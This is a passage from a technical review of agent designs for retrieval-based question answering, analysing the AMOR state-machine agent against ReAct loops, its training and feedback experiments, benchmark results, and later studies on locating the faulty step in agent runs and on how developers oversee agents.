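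AMOR has no state or branch token for declining to answer a question. The model could still write "I don't know" as its final answer, but the program would treat that like any other answer. By the definition of error recovery used above, AMOR can detect a failed search and try other documents, but it has no way to report a failure to the user.

Decompose can also output [FINISH] on its first call, and Complete then answers with no evidence. AMOR therefore fails the deletion test from the previous section twice, since it guarantees neither a search nor a passed relevance check before it answers. Both gaps would be easy to close. The program could reject [FINISH] while the evidence is empty, and NextDoc could lead to a "Failed" state when the last sub-query finds nothing.

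Guan and colleagues did extend the graph once, for a different purpose. They added a state before Complete that retrieves five similar questions, with their answers and evidence, as worked examples. This required only one new tool, one redirected transition and a retrained Complete module. In a version whose Complete module they had already retrained once, exact match on HotpotQA rose from 46.4% to 46.8%. That is two more questions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

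### Training each module separately

A designer can run AMOR on an off-the-shelf model by writing a prompt for each of the four model modules. Guan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2, training it further on examples of the task, in a stage they called the warm-up.

Training a model to run a free-form loop usually requires examples of complete runs for it to imitate. Small models rarely produce good runs, so researchers often collect them from a stronger model such as GPT-4, which also makes mistakes. Each AMOR module has its own inputs and outputs, so its training examples could be built from existing question sets, without a complete run of the agent.

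They used 50,000 examples from four public datasets: 2WikiMultiHopQA, Musique, NaturalQuestions and BoolQ. The construction starts with a question, its correct sub-queries, their answers and the supporting passages.

- **Decompose** gets one example for each sub-query, with the earlier ones already solved, and one in which everything is solved and the right output is [FINISH]. The magazine question would give three examples.
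- **Judge** sees three kinds of extract. The supporting passage is [RELEVANT], and so is any other passage from the same document. An extract from a different document, found by searching for the sub-query, is [IRRELEVANT]. Counting other passages from the right document as relevant teaches the model to recognise a useful document from a part that lacks the answer.
- **Answer** sees passages from the right document. If the supporting passage is missing, the target is [UNANSWERABLE]. If the researchers have swapped it in, the target is [ANSWERABLE] with the answer and the passage. They shuffle the passages so that position gives nothing away.
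- **Complete** gets the question and all the supporting passages, and the target is the final answer.

The researchers then sampled from these examples to balance the modules and branch tokens. The training minimises

L₁ = −𝔼[λₘ log πₘ(ŷ | ŝ)],

where ŝ is the input to module m, ŷ is the target output, πₘ is the probability that the model gives to that output when it runs as module m, and λₘ is a weight, which they set to 1 for every module. In other words, the training makes the right output more likely for each module's input.

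The four modules share most of one model. A language model of this type is a stack of blocks, each containing a component called a feed-forward network. In the last quarter of the blocks, AMOR has a separate copy of this network for each module. The copies start out identical and diverge during training. The program specifies which module is running, so the model does not have to select a copy. This lets the modules specialise without the need to store four complete models.

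One weakness of the method is that the modules' warm-up examples give the correct answer to every earlier sub-query. In a real run, Decompose may receive a wrong answer or "No Answer" from an earlier step. A second stage of training, adaptation, takes examples from the agent's own runs in a particular domain and uses feedback on each step.

### Three sets of questions

The experiments used HotpotQA, PubMedQA and QASPER, which differ a lot in how much searching they require.

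Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected about 113,000 questions by showing crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for a question that needed both. Many questions require the reader to identify a linking item first. For example, to answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the reader must find out that this person is Thom Yorke. Others compare two things, as the magazine question does. The evaluation questions are harder than average because the researchers left out those that their own model could answer with high confidence. The official test set is hidden, so Guan and colleagues drew 500 questions from the validation set. They had the agents search Wikipedia for the answers.

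*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) contains yes-or-no questions about medical research, drawn from articles whose titles are questions, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Annotators labelled 1,000 of the questions "yes", "no" or "maybe" according to the article's findings. The original task supplies the abstract without its conclusion. Guan and colleagues instead made the agent find the right abstract among 274,000, and they dropped the "maybe" questions, which left 445 for testing.

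The third set, QASPER, covers 1,585 papers on natural language processing. According to *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021), its questions are those a knowledgeable reader would have after seeing only a paper's title and abstract. The answers are free-form. Guan and colleagues tested on 382 questions and treated each paper as a separate collection, with its sections as the documents. A paper averages about 7,000 tokens, which many models at the time could have read in one call, but the researchers made the agents search because they wanted to test that skill.

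They also removed the QASPER questions labelled "unanswerable". *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) counts 810 such answers among the dataset's 7,993, or about 10%. Without these and the "maybe" questions, the tests left out most cases in which an agent should decline or express doubt. AMOR's inability to decline therefore barely lowered its scores, but it could matter a great deal to real users.

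### The comparison with ReAct

For HotpotQA and QASPER, the researchers report exact match (EM) and F1. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's answer. If the reference is "Arthur's Magazine" and the agent answers "Arthur's Magazine started first", exact match is 0 and F1 is about 0.67. For PubMedQA, they report the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers.

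The table gives the results, in percent, for models without fine-tuning. One-step retrieval is a straight pipeline that searches once with the original question and gives the model the extracts it finds (two for HotpotQA and one for the other sets).

| Model | Design | HotpotQA EM | HotpotQA F1 | PubMedQA accuracy | QASPER EM | QASPER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ReAct | 12.2 | 16.6 | 61.8 | 6.0 | 19.2 |
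| Llama-2-7B | AMOR | 26.0 | 34.6 | 62.9 | 4.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | One-step retrieval | 33.4 | 42.1 | 72.6 | 6.8 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | ReAct | 30.8 | 38.8 | 58.2 | 5.8 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | AMOR | 39.6 | 49.3 | 68.8 | 10.0 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 | ReAct | 42.0 | – | 62.1 | 7.1 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4 | AMOR | 55.2 | 65.2 | 80.0 | 11.5 | 37.4 |

AMOR beat ReAct on every measure with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on all but one with Llama-2-7B. The exception was exact match on QASPER, where ReAct scored 6.0% and AMOR 4.5%. This gap of about six questions out of 382 could easily be chance, and AMOR had the higher F1 on QASPER.

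Guan and colleagues report an average improvement over ReAct of 41.9% for Llama-2-7B, 32.1% for GPT-3.5 and 41.2% for GPT-4. These figures match the average of the relative gains in each column, so they are rather sensitive to low scores, and the differences in percentage points are a better guide. With Llama-2-7B, both HotpotQA scores more than doubled, while the relative changes in the other three columns average slightly below zero. With GPT-3.5, the largest relative gain was 72% on QASPER exact match, or about 16 more correct answers.

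The state machine beat ReAct most clearly with GPT-4 on PubMedQA, where it scored 80.0% and ReAct scored 62.1%. Both agents used the same model and retriever. With 445 questions, the 18-point gap is about six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference).

AMOR also used fewer tokens than ReAct, counting both input and output. With GPT-4, AMOR averaged 7,700 tokens per question on PubMedQA, compared with 19,000 for ReAct. On QASPER, AMOR averaged 6,300 and ReAct 25,300. The paper gives no ReAct figure for HotpotQA, where AMOR averaged 11,000. ReAct used more because each call includes the whole history, whereas most of AMOR's calls include only a few passages and a list of sub-queries. AMOR's GPT-4 figures would be lower without the worked examples in each module's prompt.

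The cost saving would probably be smaller today, because model providers now often charge less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier call, as most of a loop's input does.

### How weak the baselines were

ReAct did worse here than simpler methods in several comparisons. With GPT-3.5, one-step retrieval beat it on HotpotQA, PubMedQA and QASPER exact match. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 scored 45.0% by reasoning from memory and 42.0% as a ReAct agent with a search tool. A loop that can search repeatedly should be able to do at least as well as a single search. A loop that does worse is using its tools badly, and beating it is a fairly weak test.

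In Jin and colleagues' labelled PubMedQA questions, 55.2% of the answers are "yes" and 33.8% are "no". Without the "maybe" questions, a program that always answered "yes" would score about 62%. ReAct scored 61.8%, 58.2% and 62.1% with the three models, so it did no better than that program. AMOR with Llama-2-7B did little better, at 62.9%, so the PubMedQA scores for that model can't be used to compare the two designs.

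One-step retrieval is the harder baseline to beat. With GPT-3.5, AMOR beat it by 6.2 points on HotpotQA exact match and by 7.5 points on QASPER F1, but lost by 3.8 points on PubMedQA. The PubMedQA loss is small enough to be chance, but it may also have occurred because the questions are article titles. Searching for the whole title is already a very good way to find the right abstract, so rewriting it as a sub-query can introduce errors and is unlikely to improve the search much.

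An earlier version of Guan and colleagues' paper measured how much of the reference evidence each design collected with Llama-2-7B. On PubMedQA, one-step retrieval found 67.6% of it and AMOR without fine-tuning found 54.2%. On HotpotQA, one-step retrieval found 31.1% and AMOR 24.1%, even though those questions are supposed to need two searches. So with a weak model, the state machine made the search worse. After the warm-up, AMOR found 68.1% on PubMedQA and 44.3% on HotpotQA. The transitions were the same before and after, so this improvement came from better modules.

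The earlier version also includes one-step retrieval with a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which scored 34.8% on HotpotQA and 75.3% on PubMedQA. The warmed-up AMOR scored lower, at 30.4% and 71.2%, but the one-step pipeline had been trained on each target dataset. Once AMOR had also adapted to each dataset, it scored 41.4% and 78.2%. This suggests that the more complicated design helped on HotpotQA, and perhaps slightly on PubMedQA.

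The AMOR paper does not report results for one-step retrieval with GPT-4, so we can't tell how much of AMOR's 80.0% on PubMedQA a single search with the same model would have achieved.

### What else differed between AMOR and the loop

The comparison with ReAct was meant to show that a state machine is a better way to control an agent, but AMOR differs from ReAct in several other ways, any of which could have raised its scores.

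Some of the HotpotQA scores come from other papers. The 42.0% for GPT-4 with ReAct, for example, comes from the paper on FireAct, an agent that relies on Google Search, whereas Guan and colleagues' agent used Contriever. The 13-point gap on this dataset may therefore partly reflect differences in tools, prompts and the choice of questions. On PubMedQA and QASPER, the researchers gave every agent the same retriever, so those comparisons are cleaner.

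The limit on sub-queries also helped AMOR somewhat. The researchers set it to the largest number of reference passages for any question in the dataset, which was two for HotpotQA and one for the others. Every HotpotQA question comes from two paragraphs, so the limit matched the number of passages AMOR needed to find. ReAct could take up to 20 actions and had to determine when it had enough information. Guan and colleagues show one failure in which it stopped searching too early. AMOR's limit prevents extra searches, but it would not prevent that mistake, because Decompose can also finish early. A designer who doesn't know what users will ask could not set the limit this precisely.

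With a limit of one, Decompose runs once, without a decision about whether to continue. On PubMedQA and QASPER, AMOR was therefore close to a linear pipeline that could retry with other documents. Those results provide no evidence about its ability to break down complex questions.

The limit of one is also odd for QASPER. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) found that 43% of the usable questions in the full dataset cite more than one evidence paragraph. Guan and colleagues probably tested on an easier subset, although they describe excluding only unanswerable questions. On the full dataset, a machine with this limit would have to answer many questions from a single passage, so its coverage, in the previous section's sense, would be lower.

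The most important problem is that AMOR differs from ReAct in several ways besides its fixed transitions. It checks relevance, gives each call a much shorter context, searches for a document before searching within it, and gives each module its own instructions and worked examples. A loop could have all of these features. For instance, a designer could give it a tool that checks relevance, or remove old passages from its context. We therefore can't tell from the two systems' scores how much the fixed transitions contributed.

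Fixing the order of steps may not have been enough by itself. ReWOO, a pipeline that plans all its searches before making any, scored 30.4% on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, while ReAct scored 30.8% with the same model. Guan and colleagues point out that ReWOO doesn't check whether what it retrieved is relevant. AMOR does, and it scored 39.6%. The relevance check could explain much of that difference, but this is only weak evidence because ReWOO's score comes from its original paper, where the tools were different.

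### Results with matched tools

To account for the difference in tools, Guan and colleagues ran AMOR on HotpotQA with the tools of two other agents, LUMOS and AgentLM, both based on Llama-2-7B. LUMOS is a pipeline that plans one sub-goal at a time and turns each into actions. AgentLM is a ReAct-style loop fine-tuned on GPT-4 runs.

This required some changes to AMOR. Both agents find documents through Wikipedia's search interface, so Decompose had to output the name of a person or thing instead of a question. AgentLM finds passages by exact keyword match, so Decompose had to supply a keyword as well. The researchers rewrote the warm-up examples to match. For the comparison with LUMOS, they also had GPT-3.5 write the final answers, because LUMOS uses it to answer questions from the passages it finds. The table gives exact match in percent.

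| Tools | Other agent | Warmed-up AMOR | AMOR adapted to HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMOR's own | – | 30.4 | 43.8 |
| Those of LUMOS | 29.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 |
| Those of AgentLM | 22.3 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

The warmed-up AMOR is the fairer comparison, because the adapted version had also trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. It did slightly better with the other agents' tools than with its own, so a better search tool does not explain its lead.

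The 1.8-point advantage over LUMOS is too small to mean much, because the standard error with 500 questions per agent is about 3 points. The main results table in the same paper gives the warmed-up AMOR 33.6% with its own tools, not 30.4%, so the paper's two scores for what seems to be the same agent differ by more than AMOR's and LUMOS's scores do. LUMOS is also a fixed workflow, so this result has little bearing on whether fixed workflows are better than loops.

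The comparison with AgentLM sets a state machine against a loop with the same tools and base model, and the 9.7-point gap is unlikely to be chance. But the two agents were trained very differently. AgentLM learned from GPT-4's runs, whereas AMOR's 50,000 examples were all about answering questions, and two of the four source datasets consist of multi-hop questions much like HotpotQA's. AMOR could have won because of its training examples even if its transitions made no difference. Still, the modular design has a real advantage in that it allows such examples to be built cheaply, one module at a time.

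A better test would compare AMOR with a loop trained on the same question sets and given the same relevance check. The closest results here are the comparisons on PubMedQA and QASPER without fine-tuning, where both agents use the same model and retriever. With GPT-3.5, AMOR beat ReAct by 10.6 points on PubMedQA and by 3.8 points of F1 on QASPER. The PubMedQA gain is hard to credit to the state machine in particular, because one-step retrieval, which has no branches, scored higher than AMOR there.

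## Finding and correcting the step that went wrong

AMOR's separate modules are meant to make mistakes easier to find and correct. Guan and colleagues tested correction by giving the agent feedback on the output of every model module and then retraining it.

### Marking every output

After the warm-up, AMOR answered a set of training questions. An annotator or a program then marked each output of Decompose, Judge, Answer and Complete as right or wrong, or rewrote it. Each mark or rewrite provided a target output and a reward for training.

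| Mark | Target output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The module's own output | 1 |
| Wrong | The module's own output | 0 |
| Rewritten | The corrected output | 1 |

The training maximises

𝔼[o − β log(πₘ(ỹ | s) / πₘ⁰(ỹ | s))],

where o is the reward, ỹ is the target output, s is the module's input, πₘ⁰ is the warmed-up model and β sets the penalty for drifting away from it. Guan and colleagues optimised this with KTO, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. Training only on the outputs with a reward of 1 gave an exact match of 43.2% on HotpotQA, compared with 45.8% for KTO, so the "wrong" marks seem to have helped a little.

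In most of the experiments, a program assigned the marks using the reference answers and evidence passages that come with each dataset.

| Output | Automatic mark |
|---|---|
| Decompose: a new sub-query | Right if the search finds a document containing reference evidence |
| Decompose: [FINISH] | Right if the agent has collected all the reference passages |
| Judge: either label | Rewritten as the label that fits whether the document contains a reference passage |
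| Answer: an answer and its source | Right if the source is a reference passage |
| Answer: [UNANSWERABLE] | Right if none of the passages is a reference passage |
| Complete: the final answer | Rewritten as the reference answer if the agent has all the evidence; otherwise wrong |

An expert checked these marks on HotpotQA and found them correct for 95% of Judge's outputs and 81% to 84% of the other modules' outputs.

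One expert also marked 2,000 HotpotQA runs by hand. AMOR took about 20 steps per question, and more than half of the steps in any run are model calls, so the expert probably made at least 20,000 judgements. The paper doesn't report how long this took. The expert judged the content itself, including whether an extracted answer was correct, whereas the automatic rule only checks which passage the module cited.

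### What the feedback improved

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the agent with outcome feedback, which gives every step in a run the same verdict. The table shows the results, in percent, on HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B. Evidence recall is the share of the reference passages that the agent collected. The module accuracies come from an expert's review of 50 questions.

| Measure | Warm-up only | Outcome feedback | Process feedback, automatic marks |
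|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 33.6 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Evidence recall | 41.1 | 40.2 | 53.5 |
| Decompose accuracy | 59.5 | 61.2 | 73.0 |
| Judge accuracy | 95.3 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Answer accuracy | 77.2 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Complete accuracy | 32.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 |

With the expert's marks in place of the automatic ones, exact match rose to 50.8%.

Outcome feedback improved the final answers but not the search. Recall hardly changed, and only Complete, the module that writes the answer, clearly improved. Process feedback improved both the answers and the search.

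The five-point lead of process feedback over outcome feedback amounts to 25 questions out of 500, but process feedback also scored higher on PubMedQA (81.1% against 77.5%) and on QASPER exact match (19.1% against 9.4%). With the larger Llama-2-13B, it scored higher on all three datasets. The further gain from the expert's marks is less certain because it comes from one expert and one dataset.

The outcome feedback was rather crude, which may have inflated the gap between it and process feedback. A run counted as successful if it had collected all the reference passages, regardless of its final answer. In unsuccessful runs, the scheme trained Judge on the opposite of every label it had given. Judge was right about 95% of the time, so most of those reversed labels were probably wrong. Its accuracy did not fall in the 50-question review, but a better outcome scheme might still have narrowed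 the gap.

Module accuracies are also a poor guide to what needs fixing. The Complete module had the lowest accuracy, so the researchers retrained it on 6,000 more examples. Exact match rose from 45.8% to 46.4%, a gain of three questions. One likely reason is that the expert marked Complete wrong whenever the evidence was insufficient, even though an earlier module had caused the problem.

Their error analysis has a similar limitation, because it shows which errors are common but not which error caused a given failure. Before any fine-tuning, 60% of the cases they examined had an error in splitting up the question, 40% in extracting an answer and 64% in the final answer. Across all error types, the figures add up to 200%, so the average case had two kinds of error. After process feedback, the total was 152%.

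### A right answer from wrong steps

One of AMOR's runs shows how outcome feedback can reward mistakes. The question was whether the bands Skin Yard and Ostava were from the United States. Decompose generated a sub-question about which band Skin Yard had been part of, although Skin Yard is itself a band, and Answer output "Soundgarden". The agent made the same mistake with Ostava and got "Ladytron". But the searches had found the right articles, and Complete uses only the evidence passages, so it correctly output "no".

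Outcome feedback would reward every step of this run. The automatic process marks probably would too, because both sub-queries led to the right documents and Guan and colleagues describe the evidence as correct. A person reading the sub-queries would notice the mistake at once, which may partly explain why the expert's marks worked better.

### The missing comparison with a loop

None of the free-form loops in the paper received feedback on each step. The experiment therefore shows that process feedback helped a state machine, but not that an agent has to be one to benefit. A program could score a loop's searches with the rule used for Decompose, which checks whether a search finds a reference document. The paper's overview of earlier agents lists Reflexion, a ReAct-style loop, as using process feedback, though through prompts rather than training.

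Guan and colleagues give a reason to expect more difficulty with loops. In a failed ReAct run with GPT-3.5, several thoughts mixed correct and incorrect claims, so a single mark for the whole thought would have been misleading. An annotator could rewrite such a thought instead, but that takes more work than correcting one of Judge's labels. The paper gives only this example, so we don't know how often the problem occurs.

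### Locating errors in free-form runs

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In these systems, several model-driven agents with different roles take turns on one task. Three experts looked for the decisive error in each run, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took 84 hours in total, just under half an hour per run, and each expert was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

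Language models did much worse. With the best method for each task, GPT-4o identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the step that went wrong 14.2% of the time. Guessing a step at random would have been right about 11.6% of the time, averaged the same way. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all the methods scored close to zero.

Later methods are better but still miss most errors in long runs. *FALAT* (2026), which traces dependencies between steps, located 46.0% of the errors in Who&When's automatically generated systems, whose runs have at most ten steps, and 29.1% in the longer runs of the hand-built system.

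Finding the decisive step also depends on what the log records. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with the complete inputs and details of each system's design. A model agent that searched these logs found the decisive step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy from 30% to 33%. Errors early in a run were especially hard to find. In one system, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third.

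A loop's developer can also record inputs by saving the full context of every call. A state machine with narrow contexts may still make errors easier to find, because a person has less to read before judging a step. To check one of AMOR's relevance labels, a person needs the question, the sub-queries so far and one extract, whereas judging turn 40 of a loop may require reading the previous 39. This is plausible, but none of these studies compared how easily people found errors in the same tasks under both designs.

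### When experts disagree

There may be no single right answer to which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. For example, one analyst may expect the agent to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code.

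In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. They had models rank the steps and compared each ranking with the number of experts who had marked each step. Every model beat random guessing, but the best score on the hand-built system was 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Single labels penalise some reasonable answers, but they probably don't fully explain the models' low scores on earlier benchmarks.

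The amount of disagreement also depends on the task. Chen and colleagues gave annotators the full inputs and asked them to identify one decisive step. The annotators' initial agreement was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

AMOR's process feedback avoids some of this difficulty because an annotator can judge whether an extract is relevant to a sub-query without deciding which step made the run fail. But only one expert gave the feedback, so we can't tell whether others would have agreed.

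### Why some tests look much better

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to identify the faulty step. It scored 88.5% on Who&When Pro, where researchers deliberately introduced the errors, but 27.1% on Chen and colleagues' natural failures.

Errors introduced into agent runs on purpose seem to leave clues in the wording of the faulty step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple word-based classifier identified the faulty step in all 311 runs of one system in the Who&When Pro benchmark, even though it read each step in isolation and so could not check steps against each other. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% on the same runs. In another benchmark, a similar classifier scored 65.7% on introduced errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but only 20.0% on natural failures, compared with 54.5%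 for GPT-4.1. High scores on introduced errors are therefore weak evidence that a tool can debug real agents.

A tool can still be useful if it only narrows the search. On 126 natural failures with about nine steps each, RecordRoute's top three suggestions included the faulty step 77.8% of the time. Always picking the first three steps would have included it 51.6% of the time. Most of these studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may be better at finding errors.

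### How developers check agents in practice

An inspectable log helps only if someone inspects it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. They described four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits and instructions before giving the agent a task
- planning the work together with the agent
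- watching the agent as it runs
- reviewing the result afterwards

The first two happen before the agent does the work, so these developers were trying to guide the agent's steps as well as catch its mistakes.

The developers found it difficult to review code written by agents, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers call this "efficient, not perfect, oversight". It is a form of outcome checking, so it can miss a bad step that still leads to a good result, as in the Skin Yard run. The finding also suggests that developers will often not read a detailed log unless a tool directs them to a particular part of it.

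Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The study did not measure how many errors the developers caught, so it is better evidence of what developers do than of how well their methods work.

### Mapping a loop's run onto a state machine

A developer can get some of a state machine's inspectability without restricting the agent. The agent runs as a free-form loop, and afterwards a program assigns each step to a named state. The developer can then compare runs by their sequences of states, even if the agent used different words and tools in each.

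In *From Experience to Strategy*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this method to help agents learn from past runs. They defined states such as "StrategyPlanning" and "InformationAnalysis" by hand and mapped each run onto a path through them. If an agent both succeeded and failed on the same question, the system compared the two paths and wrote general advice about the difference. If every attempt failed, it used advice from successful runs on similar questions. It then ran the agent with and without a piece of advice and gave more weight to advice that improved the result.

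On seven question-answering datasets, this raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.334 to 0.365, and that of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.279 to 0.351. But a baseline that apparently gave the models past runs without this processing scored 0.352 with Qwen3-8B and 0.325 with Qwen3-4B, so more than half of each gain did not depend on the state machine. The experiment measured only whether the paths improved the agent's answers, so it does not show whether a person could use them to find a fault.

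The mapping depends on how the designer defines the states. In the lighthouse example, the agent in the loop searched, noted that the passage was about the ferry, searched again and answered. If a thought about a passage counts as a check, the path is Search, Check, Search, Check, Answer, the same as the state machine's. If only tool calls count, the path is Search, Search, Answer, and the agent seems to have skipped both checks. A developer who wants to count unchecked answers must first decide what counts as a check, and even then the mapping can only detect a skipped check afterwards.

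A related approach uses a graph without a fixed list of permitted transitions. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) converted each run into a graph of reasoning and action steps and had a model check it for ten kinds of failure, such as a tool call that doesn't match the purpose stated in the previous step. On Who&When's hand-built system, this method located between 22% and 34% of the decisive errors, depending on the setting. Adding structure after the run may help, but on these figures it still misses most of the decisive errors in long runs.

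### What a log of states leaves out

A log of only the states and branch tokens from the Skin Yard run would match the log of a flawless run. Judge labelled the first document [RELEVANT] for both sub-queries, and Answer labelled both sub-queries [ANSWERABLE]. The mistakes are visible only in the text of the sub-queries and answers, so a useful log has to keep each module's full input and output.

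Even a full log shows which path a run took, but not why the model chose it. If Judge labels a relevant document [IRRELEVANT], the log shows the faulty output, but the cause could be a misleading title, a vague sub-query or a weakness in the model. The designer could have Judge write a reason before its label, but as with ReAct's thoughts, the stated reason may not be what produced the label.

A developer can learn more by rerunning the module with one part of its input changed. If Judge changes its label when the title is removed, the title affected the label. This is easy when the module's input is short, and the developer can try many changes with little computation because the rest of the run doesn't have to be repeated. The same test works on a single turn of a loop if the developer has saved its context, though that context contains much more text that could have caused the choice.

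## Later experiments on question answering

The loop that AMOR beat had not been trained to search, and it often did worse than a single search. Later experiments suggest that training fixes much of this weakness, at least on multi-hop questions. Researchers have also built more state machines, but most of their comparisons change several things at once, as AMOR's did.

### Finite-state prompting for multi-hop questions

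*FSM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) used a state machine to answer multi-hop questions with GPT-3.5 and the open model Qwen-72B, without training either. *SG-FSM* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the work later that year. Each question comes with ten paragraphs in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and with 20 in MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions need two to four steps. The agent therefore has no search tool, and its "search" state only looks for the right paragraph in the supplied text.

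In each cycle of the state machine, the model writes one sub-question, answers it from the paragraphs, and judges whether the original question needs another sub-question. If the program can't parse an output, a repair state rewrites it. After two failed repairs, the run ends with a blank answer. After the last cycle, the model enters a review state, where it receives every sub-question with its answer and supporting paragraph and checks the result.

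In the formal transition rule, an output counts as "correct" if the program can parse it. A wrong date in the right format therefore passes, and only the final review can catch it.

The table shows the percentage of exact matches on 1,000 questions from each set. With step-by-step prompting, the model writes out its reasoning in a single call.

| Model | Method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
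|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Direct answer | 19.2 | 31.9 | 36.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Step-by-step prompting | 20.6 | 32.1 | 38.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | State machine, no final review | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | State machine with final review | 26.7 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Qwen-72B | Direct answer | 12.9 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| Qwen-72B | Step-by-step prompting | 14.1 | 30.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen-72B | State machine, no final review | 33.2 | 28.0 | 39.1 |
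| Qwen-72B | State machine with final review | 33.2 | 32.2 | 40.2 |

The full machine did clearly better than the alternatives on MuSiQue. On the other two sets it led the best alternative by at most 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. With GPT-3.5, the cycle without its review did seven to nine points worse than a direct answer on those two sets, so dividing the question seems to have introduced errors that the review corrected.

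Formatting also affected the results of a second test, in which the model had to supply both its answer and its evidence in a set format. On MuSiQue, step-by-step prompting with Qwen-72B produced parseable output only 7% of the time and scored 1.0%, while the state machine's output was always parseable. On HotpotQA, direct answers from GPT-3.5 were parseable about 94% of the time and scored 34.0%, compared with 28.4% for the state machine.

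Constrained decoding can now solve the formatting problem without a state machine. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) tested it on tasks such as choosing a label from a long list. Constrained decoding always gave a valid output and had the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Unconstrained models reached 95% validity in only eight of the 24.

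Wang and colleagues argue that their machine adapts its next step better than ReAct does, but their main results include no ReAct scores. The experiment therefore compares a state machine with single calls and provides little evidence about free-form loops.

### An assistant that estimates its own confidence

*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes RA-FSM, a research assistant for photonics, the engineering of devices that use light. RA-FSM's controller searches only when the model's confidence that it can answer is low.

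| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance check | The model judges whether the question is in scope | Confidence check, or Done if it is not |
| Confidence check | The model rates whether it can answer | Answer if confident; otherwise Decomposition |
| Decomposition | The model splits the question into sub-questions | Self-evaluation |
| Self-evaluation | The model rates its confidence on each part | Answer if confident on all, or after five attempts; otherwise Search online |
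| Search online | A tool fetches more documents | Self-evaluation |
| Answer | The model writes an answer with citations | Done |

If the agent runs out of attempts, it tells the user that it could not reach high confidence, whereas AMOR has no way to report failure. The program also rejects any citation of a source that the agent did not retrieve in the session, so the model can't cite invented references, though it can still misread real ones.

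On 60 photonics questions, a judge found that RA-FSM's answers matched the reference meaning 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a plain call to a GPT model, a difference of about five questions. The difference in contradictions was clearer, with 3% of RA-FSM's answers contradicting the reference, compared with 20% of the plain call's. RA-FSM cost $0.017 per question and took 55 seconds on average, compared with $0.006 and 16 seconds for the plain call.

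The plain call is a poor baseline for testing the state machine. It used 313 input tokens on average, compared with 9,304 for RA-FSM, so it apparently received no retrieved passages. A single search followed by one call might have achieved much of the improvement.

The confidence check also seems weak. The system's answers passed the check on 71.7% of the questions, and 88.4% of those answers were right. These percentages fit 38 right answers out of 43, with 51 right out of all 60. If those counts are correct, declining the other 17 questions would avoid four wrong answers but lose 13 right ones. In the notation used earlier, the check accepts right answers with probability a ≈ 0.75 and wrong ones with probability b ≈ 0.56.

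Experts from the researchers' own company also scored answers to six questions without knowing which system wrote them. They gave RA-FSM and the plain call the same average for correctness, 4.3, and rated the plain call higher for completeness and clarity. RA-FSM won overall because of its evidence score, 4.2 against 1.3. With only six questions the result is no more than suggestive, but it fits a system whose main strength is its citations.

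### Automata that follow a knowledge graph

In a knowledge graph, the answer to a question is often at the end of a path of links, such as from a newspaper to the country where it circulates and then to that country's currency. Several methods use constrained decoding to make a model write only paths that exist in the graph. The constraint is an automaton whose state is the part of the path written so far and whose transitions are the tokens that could continue it along such a path.

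The method in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) permits all paths of up to two links from the things named in the question. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B writes ten of these paths with a possible answer for each, and a general model reads them and gives the final answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the general model, the output included a right answer for 92.2% of questions in WebQuestionsSP and 75.8% in Complex WebQuestions, two standard test sets. ToG, an agent that explores the graph one link at a time, scored 82.6% and 68.5% with GPT-4.

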